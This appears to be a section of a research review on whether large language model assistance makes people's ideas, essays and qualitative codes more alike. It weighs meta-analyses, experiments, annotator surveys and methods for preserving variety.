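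Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, measured the variety of each person's ideas separately from the variety across the group. Thirty-three people worked on tasks such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with. Each used ChatGPT for half the tasks and, for the other half, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down". They produced about 15% more ideas, in 27% more categories, with ChatGPT than with the cards. The ideas on one person's list were as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards, but different people's ideas were more alike. Anderson and colleagues suggest this is because people can see their own lists and keep going until they are satisfied with the variety, but can't see anyone else's.

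The evidence for convergence in this experiment is fairly weak. It comes from embeddings, and the ideas produced with ChatGPT were nearly two words longer on average, which alone can raise similarity. The researchers found no significant difference in the number of ideas that nobody else had proposed (0.74 per person with ChatGPT and 0.97 with the cards). The cards may also have led people to more unusual ideas, in which case ChatGPT would compare better with working alone.

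In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which each participant submitted one idea. *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, where two of them work, reports that diversity fell significantly in 37 of 45 comparisons. The comparisons came from only five experiments, so the 37 results are not independent of one another. In the most striking case, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among the ideas from ChatGPT users, 94% had overlapping concepts, and nine people independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas from people without ChatGPT were all different. According to Axios' *Study* (2025), people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts, so outside help does not always narrow a group's ideas.

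### How large is the effect?

Two meta-analyses have pooled results of this kind. Both use a standardised effect size, which divides the difference between two groups by the ordinary spread within them:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average without AI}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

Hedges' *g* is the same quantity with a correction for small samples. These numbers are easier to picture as the chance that a random assisted piece of work would score higher on similarity to the rest of its group than a random unassisted piece would, assuming the scores follow bell curves. If AI made no difference, that chance would be 50%.

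Both *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) and *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found that variety fell. Their results have opposite signs because the first measured diversity, which decreased, and the second measured homogenisation, which increased. De Rooij and Biskjaer's pooled figure appears in the conference version of their paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026).

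| | Holzner and colleagues | de Rooij and Biskjaer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies | 4 | 19 |
| Effect sizes | 6 | 61 |
| Pooled effect | *g* = −0.863 | *d* = 0.334 |
| How often the assisted piece is more similar to its group | 73% | 59% |

The estimates differ mainly because the earlier one rests on a few results that varied widely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.33 to −0.40, so the true average could be close to the later estimate. Without one outlying result, the pooled effect shrinks to −0.656. Given the variation between experiments that Holzner and colleagues report, a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a very large fall in diversity to a small rise (roughly −2.0 to +0.3).

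Their choice of studies is also open to question. One of the four appears to compare stories by people with stories by 60 LLMs, which would show how varied the models are but not how assistance changes people's work. Their full review of 28 studies included an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which AI ideas *raised* collective diversity, but they left it out of the diversity estimate. Adding a seventh result of zero with equal weight would have shrunk the pooled effect from −0.86 to about −0.74.

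The 2026 estimate is the better guide to the average. The analysis covers only studies published between 2022 and early 2026 that compared people using generative AI with people working alone, according to the news report *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). The estimate held up in sensitivity checks, and the researchers found no sign that publication bias explained it.

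An effect size does not measure what share of its ideas a group has lost. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, the average distance from the centre of the group fell by a seventh, from 0.28 to 0.24, which gave a *d* of 0.47. The same fall would have given a smaller *d* if people's scores had varied more.

In the coding experiment by Gao and colleagues, pairs without AI had more distinct codes than pairs who shared a model in sequence in 84% of comparisons. That is a bigger effect than either meta-analysis found, although it concerns the number of codes per team rather than the similarity of individual pieces. Small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate effects, so the real loss is probably smaller than the five codes they measured. A replication would need about 140 teams per condition, instead of their eight, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect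 of 0.334.

### Is coding one of the tasks most at risk?

The 2026 analysis sorted experiments into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. Divergent thinking tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip, accept almost any answer. In idea generation, each answer has to address a stated problem, such as how to improve public transport. De Rooij and Biskjaer call these tasks "semantically constrained". They found the strongest homogenisation in idea generation and no strong evidence of differences among the other three groups.

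Dolan suggests that people rely more on an AI's predictable suggestions when a task needs a specific solution. The analysis can't confirm this, because studies that used transport problems may also have used different models, instructions or participants from studies that used paperclips. A stronger test would randomly assign people to more and less constrained versions of the same task.

The analysis covers creative work, so extending the result to qualitative coding is an inference. Open coding resembles the transport task more than the paperclip task, because a code has to fit a particular passage, the answer is short, and the coder can see at once whether a suggestion is acceptable. This fits Mikeda's hypothesis that people stop looking for alternatives sooner when the task is fixed.

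But a task can be so constrained that there is little variety to lose, as with the pathologists who extracted facts from cancer reports. The tasks most vulnerable to losing variety may be those where a passage allows several readings but one comes to mind easily. Much open coding is like this, as is the annotation of opinions and emotions.

### Do diverse people stay diverse?

Teams sometimes recruit coders with different backgrounds so that they will notice different things. Dong and Yakura (2026) provide the closest test of whether AI undermines this, in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. Their 644 participants were native English speakers and non-native speakers with 34 first languages. Each wrote four metaphors in English for experiences such as sitting through a boring class, and briefly explained each one.

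One group worked alone. Another saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o before writing. A third wrote their own metaphors first and then received suggestions only for the explanation. The table shows how similar the metaphors were to their group's average, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 | 0.024 |
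| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 | 0.006 |
| AI suggests explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.018 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were significantly more varied than the native speakers'. When GPT-4o suggested the metaphors, variety fell in both groups, and the difference between them was no longer detectable. Dong and Yakura write at one point that AI ideas "erased" the non-native speakers' advantage. That claim is too strong, because the change in the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.28) and the true gap may have shrunk only a little. The evidence that both groups lost variety is much stronger.

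If the same thing happens when an engineer and a social scientist code one set of interviews, a shared suggestion could remove more variety from their codes than from those of two engineers, because their codes would have differed more without it. LLMs don't seem to be a substitute for such a mixed team. When the researchers had three LLMs write metaphors in the role of each participant, using the participant's real background, the results were less varied than those of any human group.

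People who received suggestions only for their explanations kept nearly all the variety in their metaphors. But their metaphors and explanations, analysed together, were significantly more alike than those of people without AI, because the wording had converged even though the ideas stayed different. In a coding team, an LLM that polished everyone's code definitions might likewise make them sound alike without removing any interpretations, and researchers using an embedding-based measure could mistake this for a loss of ideas.

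AI polishing can change more than wording. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment with 486 people, an LLM either rewrote participants' ideas or used questions or suggestions to prompt participants to develop them. Rewriting produced better but less varied ideas, even though the participants had come up with the initial ideas. Having people write first may therefore do little to preserve variety if the AI can then replace what they wrote.

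### What changed in student essays

Essays can converge in structure as well as in content. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) started with 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one three times, with different instructions, and write another 1,375 from scratch. GPT-5 then scored all 6,875 essays on features such as how well their paragraphs connect and how many viewpoints they consider.

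The variance in scores for logical connection fell by 68% to 78%, mostly because weak essays improved. With the simple instruction to improve the essay, the average for the lowest third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while the average for the highest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Few teachers would object to this kind of uniformity, which is closer to correcting careless labels than to losing an interpretation.

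The scores for the number of viewpoints spread out more under all three instructions, which Inoshita and colleagues describe as diversification. But these scores measure how many viewpoints an essay has and how well it combines them, not which viewpoints they are. If GPT-5-mini added the same counterargument to half the essays, the scores could spread out while the arguments became more alike.

The effect also depended on the instructions. The variance in the depth of argument fell by about half when GPT-5-mini was asked to improve the essay or rewrite it in its own way, but rose by 89% when it was asked to strengthen the argument and add rebuttals. No students used AI in this study, so the results show what an LLM does to finished essays. A student who could reject its changes might keep more of the original structure.

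*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, draws on personal statements by 372,793 people who applied to college before or after ChatGPT's release. They hypothesized that LLMs make wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike, and concluded that the creative link between words and ideas is weakening. If this happens in coding too, counting different labels would miss the loss of variety in ideas until someone merged the synonyms.

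The 2026 meta-analysis also found a small but significant loss of variety in real-world comparisons of this type, which included published essays and visual art. These studies cover ordinary use, where people can ignore the AI. They support the experimental findings, but they cannot show the cause on their own because other things also changed between the two periods.

### After the AI is withdrawn

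Some experiments gave participants a new task without AI after they had worked with it. De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled these experiments and found that people who had used AI still produced more similar work. They describe a possible "rub-off" effect on how people think (quoted in Dolan), but call the evidence preliminary because it comes from few studies. Nguyen and colleagues cite a follow-up study that reported lasting homogenisation after people lost access to AI.

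Writers' own text stayed varied when they wrote essays with InstructGPT, which appears to point the other way. However, the model had already supplied some of the points in those essays, so the writers may have had less reason to repeat its ideas in their own words. An experiment that removes the AI and then sets a new topic is a better test of a lasting change in thinking.

In qualitative coding, some effects of AI suggestions will almost certainly persist simply because coders are supposed to reuse their codes. If a coder accepts the suggested code "uncertain about the future" during the first interview, they will probably apply it to later interviews even after switching the tool off. Using AI only at the start could therefore shape the whole project without changing how anyone thinks. An experiment in which coders work first with suggestions and then without them may also underestimate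 the effect of the suggestions, because the supposedly unassisted work already contains the AI's codes.

### When AI ideas add variety

The clearest contrary result comes from Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They collected 3,414 ideas from 844 volunteers, who were asked for creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, participants ranked a set of example ideas. In the control group, all the examples came from people, and each participant's answer became an example for later participants. In the other groups, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT.

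People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection of ideas than the control group, whether or not the researchers labelled the AI ideas as AI-generated. Their ideas were no more creative by the study's automated measure. The effect on variety was small or absent when people saw only a few AI examples.

Much of the contrast with the other experiments comes from the control group, whose members saw other people's ideas instead of working alone. Their answers became more alike as the chain went on, and the AI examples interrupted this convergence by replacing some of the human ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues also point out that their participants only saw the AI's ideas, while people in most other studies worked with an AI on their own answers.

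The shared suggestion model in Gao and colleagues' experiment passed on only the pair's own codes, so it was more like the chain of human examples than like ChatGPT. Ashkinaze and colleagues' results suggest that a general LLM could widen the range of codes in a team whose members already see each other's codes, even if it would narrow the range in a team whose members work independently. No coding experiment has compared these two situations.

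The effect may also change direction over time. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI systems, or both wrote stories over repeated rounds. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories and then lost variety. The mixed networks began with about as much variety as the human-only ones, but gained the most and finished with the most varied stories. This fits the equation by Nguyen and colleagues, in which a mixture can be more varied than either source alone.

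In those networks, AI systems contributed separately alongside people, whereas in most coding tools the AI's suggestions become part of each person's own work. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends the experiment by Doshi and Hauser with plots from ten AI personas, and attributes the loss of variety partly to giving everyone the same version of an AI. A team might therefore get more variety from an LLM that codes the interviews separately, as an extra member, than from one that suggests codes to every coder.

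## Observation and interviews: AI suggestions in working practice

In the experiments, researchers decided when coders saw an AI's suggestions. In ordinary projects, coders decide for themselves, and some crowd workers use AI without telling anyone. Interviews, surveys and computer logs can show what people accept from AI and how common its use is, but they are weak evidence on whether AI makes codes more alike because they can't show what the same people would have written without it.

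### What researchers accept and refuse

In *From Assistance to Autonomy*, Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 human-computer interaction researchers, 12 of them early in their careers. Almost all were open to some help from AI, and one was strongly opposed. They readily accepted it for transcription and other technical tasks. Several also wanted AI to suggest codes that they could reject, and a few would let it apply a finished codebook if they could check a sample of its work. Nobody wanted it to do a whole analysis, and one doubted that it could replace the conversations in which a team builds its themes.

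Disagreement is a burden in these researchers' projects. One described agreement with a colleague as a "cruel 20–30%", and another had met colleagues nearly every day to raise their agreement score. A tool that makes coders agree sooner would appeal to both. But one senior researcher asked whose labels an AI should learn from when the team already agrees so little.

No choice of whose codes a shared model learns from is neutral. If it learns from everyone, it will mostly repeat the codes of whoever has labelled the most text so far, as the slower partners in the CoAIcoder experiment found. If it learns only from the lead researcher, it passes that person's reading on to the junior coders. If it learns only from passages on which the coders agree, it has no examples of the disputed readings. Any of these options could raise agreement before the team has worked out why its coders disagreed.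 Giving each coder a separate model avoids this problem but doesn't resolve their disagreements.

Puranik and colleagues asked 16 qualitative researchers to rank three ways of working:

| | Ranked first | Ranked last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People code without AI | 7 | 5 |
| AI codes first, people review | 5 | 4 |
| People code first, AI reviews | 4 | 7 |

The least popular option is the only one that uses AI and still leaves a record of what the coder thought before the AI contributed. Some participants disliked it because it meant extra work, others because it reversed the roles they wanted. One said, "I do not want the AI to check my work". But people who ranked this option first said that coding the data themselves made the results feel like theirs.

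These counts are too small to describe researchers in general. The five participants who worked in industry all preferred some AI involvement, so a different mix of people could have reversed the order. Participants had also just tried a prototype that showed AI-generated themes, and Puranik and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored participants' idea of what AI is for.

Puranik and colleagues also worry that AI suggestions would change team meetings. Coders who now build an interpretation together might instead discuss whether to accept the AI's, and ownership would come to mean approving codes rather than writing them. This is a prediction, since they did not observe any teams at work. One participant described a more benign use, in which the AI did not replace a human coder. When she had no collaborator, she asked ChatGPT for themes and compared them with her own.

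### What researchers do with the suggestions

In *DeTAILS*, Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace recorded what people did as well as what they said. They recruited 18 researchers, from novices with less than a year's experience of thematic analysis to experts with more than four years. Each analysed 30 Reddit discussions from a forum of their choice, using a tool that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tool proposed codes, applied them to the posts and grouped them into themes, and participants could edit the results at every stage.

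In interviews, participants stressed checking and control. One said she would spend "probably a week" checking the output before using it in a study, and another would rather have done the initial coding alone. But according to the logs, they changed very little of the AI's output. Sharma and colleagues compared that output with the version each participant kept, using F1 scores, where 1 means no change. The median was 0.96 for the initial codes and 0.99 for the codes applied to the remaining posts. For the themes, the score was 1.00 for all 18 participants, so the measure detected no changes. Novices and experts did not differ significantly, though with six people in each group, only a large difference would have been significant.

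The scores for codes probably understate the editing, because a reworded code earned partial credit for being similar to the original. Participants also spent longer on the initial codes than on most other stages, which suggests that they read them. They may have kept the output because it was good, or because a two-hour session with no publication at the end gave them little reason to improve it. Even so, the gap between the interviews and the logs is a reason to be careful with interviews, because people can sincerely feel in control of an analysis that they have left almost as the AI wrote it. Similarly, the expert who disliked CollabCoder still took every initial code from it.

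Nobody in the study coded the same posts without AI, so we can't tell from the logs which codes the suggestions displaced. Each participant also analysed a different forum, so their codes can't be compared with each other. Sharma and colleagues point out that two analysts using the tool on the same data might produce different codebooks, because an LLM's output varies from run to run. But if both analysts kept that output nearly unchanged, most of the difference between their codebooks would come from chance in the model rather than from the analysts.

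### The dispute over interpretation

In the letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries say that AI should have no part in reflexive analysis, however carefully people check it. Two of them, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, developed reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers treat their own background and perspective as part of the method, examine how these shape their reading, and don't seek high agreement between coders. Glessmer (2026) summarises the letter's three grounds: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by humans, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it.

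Better models could weaken the first ground, which depends on what AI can do, but not the argument from method. If an analysis is supposed to be one person's considered reading, from a standpoint the reader knows about, then even an excellent suggestion replaces that reading with something else. Checking the suggestion afterwards doesn't restore the original reading, because the researcher is by then responding to what the AI proposed. The DeTAILS study gives this some support. Sharma and colleagues had hoped to encourage reflexive analysis, but found that participants mostly reflected on whether the AI was right and seldom on their own assumptions.

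This argument has much less force when a team applies a settled codebook, where nobody wants a personal reading of each passage. But the letter sometimes makes a broader claim. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, quotes its statement that qualitative research in general "should remain a distinctly human practice". Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, also reject generative AI for all qualitative coding, but on the practical grounds that companies document their models poorly and keep them opaque, and that the models make things up. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, reply that generative AI is a varied set of models, many of which scholars can configure because they are open. This answers the complaint about commercial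 secrecy better than the one about opacity, since a researcher who runs an open model still can't see why it suggested a particular code.

De Paoli thinks the critics are asking the wrong question, and that researchers should study the person and the LLM as one system and test whether its analyses come close enough to a human analyst's. The letter's lead author, with other colleagues, had already tested Microsoft's Copilot on five public datasets in 2024. One dataset contained material from 12 parents and 21 practitioners. The original researchers had found 10 themes and 18 subthemes across both groups, while Copilot produced eight themes, all about the parents. Copilot also gave eight quotations, but it had invented seven and altered the other.

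De Paoli objects that the testers uploaded everything at once, asked for every step of the analysis in a single prompt and barely refined that prompt. This is fair if the aim is to learn what a careful user could achieve, and the test used Copilot as it was two years ago. But hurried users do work like this, and a team that started from Copilot's list would have had no themes about most of its participants.

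Theories, supervisors and colleagues already shape what a coder notices. The case for adding AI as another reader is that it may lead researchers to question habits they all share. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that rejecting AI entirely could close off new methods, and argue for using it critically.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a survey of researchers who work with language data, is a good small example of using an LLM as an additional reader. Two authors separately looked for themes in 127 written answers, and an LLM did the same task in parallel. The authors merged their own lists into 26 themes before they went through the LLM's list, which overlapped heavily with theirs and contained many near-duplicates. It also contained two themes they thought worth adding, "Risk of distorted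 results" and "Loss of creativity", which they had either missed or folded into other themes. Because they had already completed their own list, the LLM's suggestions could add to it but not narrow it.

The signatories would presumably still object, since Times Higher Education's *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* quotes their letter as calling generative AI "inappropriate in all phases" of reflexive analysis. But the phase matters a great deal for variety. Theory predicts the most narrowing when suggestions arrive before a coder has formed an opinion, which is also when the methodological argument against them is strongest.

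Researchers' published positions on AI may not reflect how they use it. According to *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted* (2025), scholars highlight the risks of AI in qualitative research "while quietly relying on it".

### Crowd workers and survey participants who use AI

Undeclared AI use matters most when researchers treat the results as independent human judgements. Estimates of how common it is vary widely. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed users of Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, and 34% said they had used LLMs to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers had promised about 800 participants that admitting this would not affect their eligibility for later studies.

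Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of AI use in participants' behaviour instead of asking them about it. They ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They flagged fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific for suspected AI use, but more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. An earlier study they cite estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI when summarising texts.

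The two Prolific figures are compatible, because one counts people who had ever used an LLM in a survey and the other counts use in a single short survey. Neither is exact, since people may not admit to using AI, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions and had only about 50 people per version of the survey. But no plausible error of this kind would close the gap between the two platforms, so a single prevalence figure for "crowd workers" means little.

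These figures are also more than a year old, from before AI agents that can operate a web browser were generally available. Prolific has since run its own study, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports its conclusion as "not yet". Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate online surveys, declined to take part. He pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not let outside researchers use its authenticity checker. A chatbot completing a whole survey is also a different problem from a person pasting in one answer.

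Zhang and colleagues measured variety most directly, by comparing answers that people wrote in three studies before ChatGPT's release with LLM-generated text. The LLM text was more homogeneous and more positive. This comparison simulated what would happen if people pasted in LLM answers without editing them. Participants who use an LLM only to tidy their grammar would probably keep more of their own content.

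The effect is harder to measure in real responses because researchers often identify AI use by the similarity they want to measure. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from an LLM, and 14 of the 44 named high similarity between workers' answers as a sign. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) warns of "artificial consistency across responses", but it also uses matching passages as evidence that answers came from AI. Any set of answers selected this way will look homogeneous, even if AI doesn't make answers more alike in general.

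A difference between AI users and other participants also doesn't show that AI caused it. Someone who pastes in an AI answer may care less about the task and might have written something short and generic anyway. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for a separate group on Mechanical Turk, AI use fell but data quality got worse, so removing the AI did not produce more thoughtful, varied answers. The before-and-after comparisons in the 2026 meta-analysis of creative work have the same weakness.

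All of this evidence concerns written answers. Workers who ask an LLM which label fits and then tick a box leave no pasted text to find, and there seems to be no good estimate of how often they do so. The effect on the final labels would depend heavily on that rate. If three annotators label each item, the majority label wins, and everyone who uses AI copies the same model, then AI users form a majority on about 3% of items when 10% of annotators use it. When 80% use it, they form a majority on about 90% of items, so most of the labels presented as human are the model's.

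Secret use would also affect the experiments on annotators. If some people in the control group consulted an LLM, the assisted and unassisted groups would differ less than they should, and the experiment would understate the effect of suggestions.

### What papers report about their annotators

Readers of a published dataset usually can't tell whether its annotators had help from AI. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how 1,603 papers from the main language technology conferences, dated 2018 to 2025, describe 2,667 human annotation tasks. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details. In a test on 72 tasks, it matched the agreed human answers 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (79%).

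Papers gave the source of the annotators for 90% of tasks and the number of items for 86%, but they described how people did the work much less often. Readers could obtain the guidelines for only 34% of tasks, and papers mentioned training for only 19%. These rates may be too high, because the researchers searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation or similar terms. Reporting improved until about 2022 and more slowly after that, although the conferences introduced a checklist for authors that year.

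None of the survey's 26 categories records whether annotators saw machine suggestions, so the survey doesn't show how often papers disclose this. Readers would expect to find this information in the guidelines and the account of training, but most papers provide neither. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers using LLMs as annotators report the exact model, the prompts and the method of validation. A project in which people correct an LLM's labels could easily fall outside both sets of rules, since the researchers can truthfully describe the annotators as human.

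Some researchers don't disclose LLM-generated answers even when they know about them. Of the 44 researchers who had seen such answers, six told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had kept them without any special treatment, and another 12 had kept them with a label.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that papers report less about annotation when they use it to evaluate a model than when they use it to build a dataset. The omission can do the most damage in evaluation. If a paper reported a score as inflated as GPT-4's in the New York experiment and described the annotators only as crowd workers, readers would have no reason to doubt the score.

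## Experiments on ways to keep variety

Usually, one model offers everyone a finished label as soon as they start reading. Researchers have tried changing where the suggestions come from, when people see them, and what rewards and information people have while they work. Most of these experiments involved stories, essays or product pitches rather than coding. A coder can just click "accept", while a writer who makes the final decision still has to compose sentences, and this difference affects nearly all the results.

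### Varying the source

One way to keep variety is to have a single model answer as different characters. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* tested this by having GPT-4o write 30 story plots as each of ten personas, including a comedy lover from the Caribbean and a North American entrepreneur who likes graphic novels. For comparison, the researchers ran Doshi and Hauser's plain request 30 times with GPT-4. On a 100-point scale, the average similarity was 91.0 between plots from the plain request, 87.4 between plots by the same persona and 82.9 between plots by different personas.

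Even a single persona's plots were more varied than those from the plain request, so the differences between characters don't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o's output may be more varied than GPT-4's. Each persona's plots also came from a single request, so the model could avoid repeating itself, while with the plain request it started afresh each time.

In the second part of the study, 97 people wrote short stories. Some wrote alone, and others could see either one plot or up to five, drawn at random from the personas' pool. The assisted stories were no more alike than the unassisted ones. With one plot, similarity to the group average was 0.49 points lower (95% confidence interval roughly −1.4 to +0.5), so a rise as large as the 0.87 points that Doshi and Hauser found looks unlikely. But no group in the new study received plots from the plain request, and a comparison with Doshi and Hauser's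 experiment, which used different models and participants, is weak evidence about the effect of personas.

This experiment did not involve coding, and Borchers's test of personas on coding used only AI agents. Unlike a story, a code has to fit the passage, so a persona may change the wording of a code more than the interpretation.

Nguyen and colleagues compared a single Qwen model with no persona to a mixture that drew at random on that model and four others, each answering as a persona such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington. The tasks were to write a very short story or to explain an odd event, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one. The single model's explanations included a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter. People suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud, and aliens stealing the stars'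 energy.

The researchers collected about 50 answers for each of eight tasks in each of 11 arrangements. The table shows how much diversity the mixture added compared with the single model, in percentage points, where 100% is the diversity of people working without AI.

| How people used the AI | Explanations | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied its answer | +44 | +46 |
| Wrote a draft for it to finish | +14 | +18 |
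| Gave it ideas to write up | +13 | +18 |
| Edited its draft | +4 | +14 |
| Wrote an answer from its ideas | −2 | +8 |

The mixture helped most when people copied the AI's answers. In that case, adding personas to the same Qwen model produced more than half of the gain, so a team with access to only one model could still get part of the benefit. The mixture helped little when people wrote their own answers from the AI's ideas, because they had lost little variety with the single model. Their explanations were already more varied than those of unassisted people, and their stories were only slightly less varied.

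A smaller test used three human judges instead of embeddings. Without knowing the sources, they grouped the explanations in each set of 20 by idea. They found an average of 7.5 ideas in the sets by unassisted people, 1.8 in those by GPT-5.4, and 7.2 in those by a mixture of ten other models with personas. When people wrote their own answers after seeing the AI's ideas, the averages were 7.7 with GPT-5.4 and 8.5 with the mixture. The test covered only two tasks, so the small differences mean little, but if people had copied from GPT-5.4, the group would clearly have lost most of its ideas.

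In another test, keeping variety meant giving up most of the time saved. Participants could choose whether to accept help from GPT-5.4. When it offered finished answers, half accepted. Compared with unassisted people, the group's diversity was 16% lower, but its average time was 40% shorter and its quality ratings were 24% higher. When GPT-5.4 offered only short ideas, two-thirds accepted. Diversity was 5% higher than among unassisted people, average time was 12% shorter, and quality ratings were 5% lower.

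Nguyen and colleagues did not test coding, and their most promising arrangement may not transfer to it. The AI's ideas were phrases of three to five words, about the length of a code. A coder can enter such a phrase unchanged, whereas a writer still has to write a story from it. Accepting a suggested code is therefore more like copying a finished answer, where relying on one model does the most harm and a mixture helps most. The mixture would have drawbacks in coding too, because coders who receive different suggestions will probably agree less, and some of the more unusual suggestions won't fit the passage.

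### Two assistants for each writer

Another approach gives everyone the same two assistants, each with its own job, rather than drawing from a mixture to give different people different suggestions. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* with 247 people, who each wrote an argumentative and a creative essay. Some had no AI, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some had both. In the argumentative essays, for example, one of the two assistants raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence.

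The average similarity between the essays' key points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Compared with no AI, using one assistant made the essays significantly more alike, but using two did not. The difference between one assistant and two was not significant (p = 0.065), so the evidence that a second assistant helps keep variety is suggestive at best. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a second model from the effect of giving the assistants specialised roles.

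Essays written with one or two assistants scored higher than unassisted essays, with no significant difference between using one and using two. But more people felt overwhelmed or confused with two, and one participant found it "a bit distracting" when suggestions from both popped up.

The results for one assistant are also relevant to teams whose members use different chatbots. Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned each writer in that group to Claude or GPT, so many of the essays they compared came from people using different models. The group's essays still became more alike, which fits Jiang and colleagues' warning about mixing models, although the experiment had no group in which everyone used the same model. The experiment also tested essay writing rather than coding. In coding, a second assistant could be assigned to propose a rival interpretation of each passage.

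### Showing suggestions after a first judgement

If anchoring is the main problem, people could label the text first and see the AI's answer afterwards. In *WhoSaidIt*, the annotation project at Duolingo, Gao and colleagues chose this order because of the anchoring that Choi, Schroeder and their colleagues had found. A senior expert then checked a random sample of labels and some of the disagreements between the annotator and the model. The annotator's label stayed unless there was clear evidence for changing it.

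This order lets the expert concentrate on disputed items. But the project had only one annotator per language and no group that saw suggestions first, so we can't tell how the order affected variety, agreement or speed. The order also saves no time on the first judgement, because annotators still judge every item themselves, and checking the AI's answers adds work.

GPT-4o had helped to shape the new guidelines, so even the annotators' first judgements were not fully independent of AI. Under those guidelines, labels for the speaker's gender changed greatly in English and Chinese (kappa between old and new labels was below 0.1) but little in Japanese and Italian (above 0.9). These figures show that guidelines can change labels substantially before an annotator sees any suggestion, but they don't measure GPT-4o's influence, because the sample favoured disputed texts and human experts wrote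 the final rules.

Judging first also does little to protect variety if the AI can overwrite the result. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, when people wrote a draft for a single model to finish, the group's answers were less varied than those of people working alone.

### Where in the process people work

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested where a person's contribution is most likely to survive in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* They divided story writing into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. In each chain, a different person or a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo did each stage and passed the work to the next. In four of the six conditions, people filled one role and the AI did the rest. Diversity here means how much stories from the same prompt differed between chains.

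| Work done by people | Average diversity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.19 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Drafting | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Everything | 0.53 |

Reviewers could only comment on the story, and the AI determined how their comments were used, so reviewing added almost no variety. Human plans and human drafts led to equally varied stories at first, but the later AI stages removed more of the variety that came from the drafts. People who wrote drafts had worked from an AI's plan, so their stories may have shared more of the underlying plot. When revising, GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded and elaborated on the existing text, which would leave much of a human plan intact.

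Average creativity ratings in the four mixed conditions ranged from 4.54 out of 7 for stories revised by people to 5.33 for stories reviewed by people, but the differences between these conditions were not significant. Revising took more human work than planning, because people revised each story twice but planned it once. The small advantage of revising over planning in the table was not significant either.

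Li and colleagues tested stories, but their results suggest that in qualitative coding, people could invent the codes and write the codebook, and an LLM could then apply it. The LLM would mostly work within their categories. This corresponds to human planning, and people would do the part of open coding where the most variety could be lost. However, that is also the slowest part of the work.

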